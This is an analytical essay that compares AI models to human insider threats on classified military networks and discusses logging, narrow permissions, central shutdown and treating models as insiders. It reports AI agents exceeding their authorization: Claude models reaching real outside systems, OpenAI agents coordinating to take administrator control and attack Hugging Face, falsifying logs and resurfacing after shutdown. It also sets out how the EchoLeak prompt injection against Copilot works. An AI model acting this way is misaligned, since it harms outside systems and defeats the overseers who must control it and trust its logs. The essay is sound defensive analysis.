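A model may behave worse when it believes it is being tested, since an action that would be harmful in reality may look harmless in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, although in most of them the model probably had no chance to gain such access.

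Military staff run exercises as well as operations. If they use the same AI component for both, someone could wrongly tell it that a real operation is an exercise, or leave an instruction from an earlier exercise in place.

Tests like these can establish that a behavior is possible, identify conditions that bring it out and compare one version of a model with another. They cannot show how often the behavior would occur in a military system with different instructions, tools and tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", but it defines that threat as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and misbehaves only in deployment, so the conclusion follows from the definition. It is not known whether any model in use fits that definition, and reviewers who examine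 a model's internal workings have evidence beyond its behavior.

### Speed, and the same faults everywhere

Manning copied files quickly with a free download tool, so doing that does not require AI. An AI agent can also speed up the decisions a person used to make, such as what to look for next and how to get past a refusal. According to OpenAI, the agents at Hugging Face went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

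Agents can also work through the night, whereas Manning worked shifts of about 12 hours. Operators can limit this advantage, because each agent has a budget and stops when its run ends. Activity at Hugging Face dropped sharply on July 12 after a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR could not establish why they stopped.

Fast activity ought to be easier to notice, but only where it is unusual, and it was not unusual in Snowden's job. Even on a quiet day, an AI component that runs searches on behalf of thousands of users would open far more files than he did.

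The most important difference is probably that one model can hold many positions. Suppose a network has 1,000 positions, and each holder has a one-in-1,000 chance of abusing access. If the holders are people who act independently, on average one will abuse it. There is a 37 percent chance that nobody will, and about a one-in-nine-million chance that ten or more will. Now suppose a single model holds all 1,000 positions and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that would make it abuse access in every position. The average is still one, but there is a 99.9 percent chance of no abuse and a 0.1 percent chance of abuse from all 1,000 positions at once.

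Real models fall between these extremes, because a fault may show only in certain situations. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion. But the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. Most of the others never found the message board, so their absence from the attack is weak evidence that they would have refused.

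Using several models should reduce the risk of a common failure if the models really differ, but product names are not a reliable guide to whether they do. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An agency that bought both for variety would get different safeguards, but both products would share the underlying model's faults.

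### Logs, permissions and shutdown

Other differences favor the defender. Software can record every file an AI component opens, and often the reasoning the model writes as it works. Nobody had such a record for Manning or Snowden. METR's investigators could describe the agents' motives only because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

However, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had made the log misrepresent what had happened. METR found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler cases. The transcripts were also far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it describing a plainly malicious act in misleadingly mild terms.

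Logging also helps only if someone acts on what is logged. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the software service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After a second alert on July 5, staff found evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It made the connection on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Teixeira's unit had similarly noticed his activity several times and let him continue.

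Narrow permissions are a stronger protection because they work even if nobody is watching. An engineer can give a program access to exactly 5,000 files, and the server will refuse access to any others. But this protection can fail if the software enforcing it has a flaw. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential, and agents used a flaw to turn it into administrator rights. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July and blocked the vulnerable paths, but agents found another way through within days.

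Central shutdown also has no human equivalent, since an agency can switch off a model in every position but would have to suspend 1,000 analysts one by one. In practice, the shutdown took OpenAI more than a week. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after investigating the July 19 alert, and staff reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down by July 23, but on July 29 they found another version still running. Shutting down one model also doesn't remove what it has stored. On July 19, agents running a different model recovered material that earlier agents had left in the software service and used it to regain administrator access.

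A headquarters that turned the model off would also lose the functions it performed. Commanders who had replaced several older systems with one AI-supported map might hesitate to turn it off during a battle in response to an ambiguous alert.

The most important protection against theft may be that an AI component cannot carry material out of a building, as Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all did. Software on SIPRNet would need a person's help to do so. The OpenAI agents got out because their software service could reach the internet, so the incident is not evidence that a model could cross a true air gap.

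People do carry an AI component's work off its network, though, in briefings and in files they transfer to other networks. A component with editing rights could also do damage without getting information out.

### Planted text and the infected thumb drive

A model with no harmful disposition can still do harm if an outsider takes control of it. In prompt injection, someone plants text in data that a model will read, and the model treats that text as instructions. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both the user's request and any documents as text, and they have no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read.

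*EchoLeak* (2025) analyzes a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and any file the user can open. An attacker outside the organization, with no access to Copilot, sends an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot also reads the email, and its answer passes the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and other defenses.

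The infected thumb drives of 2008 worked in a broadly similar way, since autorun made Windows treat a file on the drive as a command. In both cases the outsider gained access through an innocent user's account and so needed no password.

The remedy is much harder to apply to AI. Administrators could switch off autorun and lose only a convenience, but an assistant that stopped reading documents would be useless. Administrators can instead limit what the assistant may open or do after it reads a document from an outside source, though this makes it somewhat less useful.

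An air gap would block the last step of EchoLeak, as it blocked the signals from agent.btz, but it would do less to prevent other kinds of harm. The worm's makers had no way to send it orders on SIPRNet, whereas planted text already contains its instructions. If someone moved a document containing such text onto a classified network, the text could lead an assistant to leave a warning out of a summary or, if the assistant had editing tools, to change a record. No public evidence indicates that this has happened on an American classified network. Such an attack might be hard to recognize, since a missing sentence in a summary looks like an ordinary mistake.

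### Managing models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed in October 2026 that organizations treat AI models as insider risks (*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*). He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, whether or not it is malicious. He recommends familiar measures: give each model an identity, limit its privileges, log what it does and contain it. The controls must sit outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them. He accepts that models can check one another, but warns that this alone produces "nested black boxes". METR's dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the problem.

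*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) presents the essay as seven rules. The brake would let an authorized person stop a model in the middle of a task. Microsoft sells much of the software that would surround other companies' models, so Nadella has a commercial interest in moving control into that software. The advice may still be right, and EchoLeak gave Microsoft a reason to follow it.

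Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025), published a year earlier, was friendlier. It warned that workplace agents could turn against their users, but also predicted that successful organizations would treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". The two attitudes are compatible, since intelligence agencies have long trusted their analysts with secrets while logging what they open.

The comparison is less useful where insider programs depend on facts about people. Prison sentences deter some potential leakers but don't deter a model. Background checks look at debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, none of which a new model has. Manning's supervisors could see warning signs in her behavior at the office, but a model has no comparable behavior outside its tasks. Nadella's measures mostly avoid this problem because they restrict what a model can do, whatever its motives. They still depend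 on the controls holding, and OpenAI's agents broke through several.

A more serious objection, raised by the attack on Hugging Face, is that agents can work together. Insider programs look for one person who behaves differently from colleagues, and all three leakers acted alone. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed separately. If hundreds of agents did the same forbidden thing, software that flags outliers would also classify it as normal.

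An agency that manages models as insiders would therefore have to assess groups of agents as well as single accounts. If agents can exchange files, the agency would have to count everything that any of them can open.
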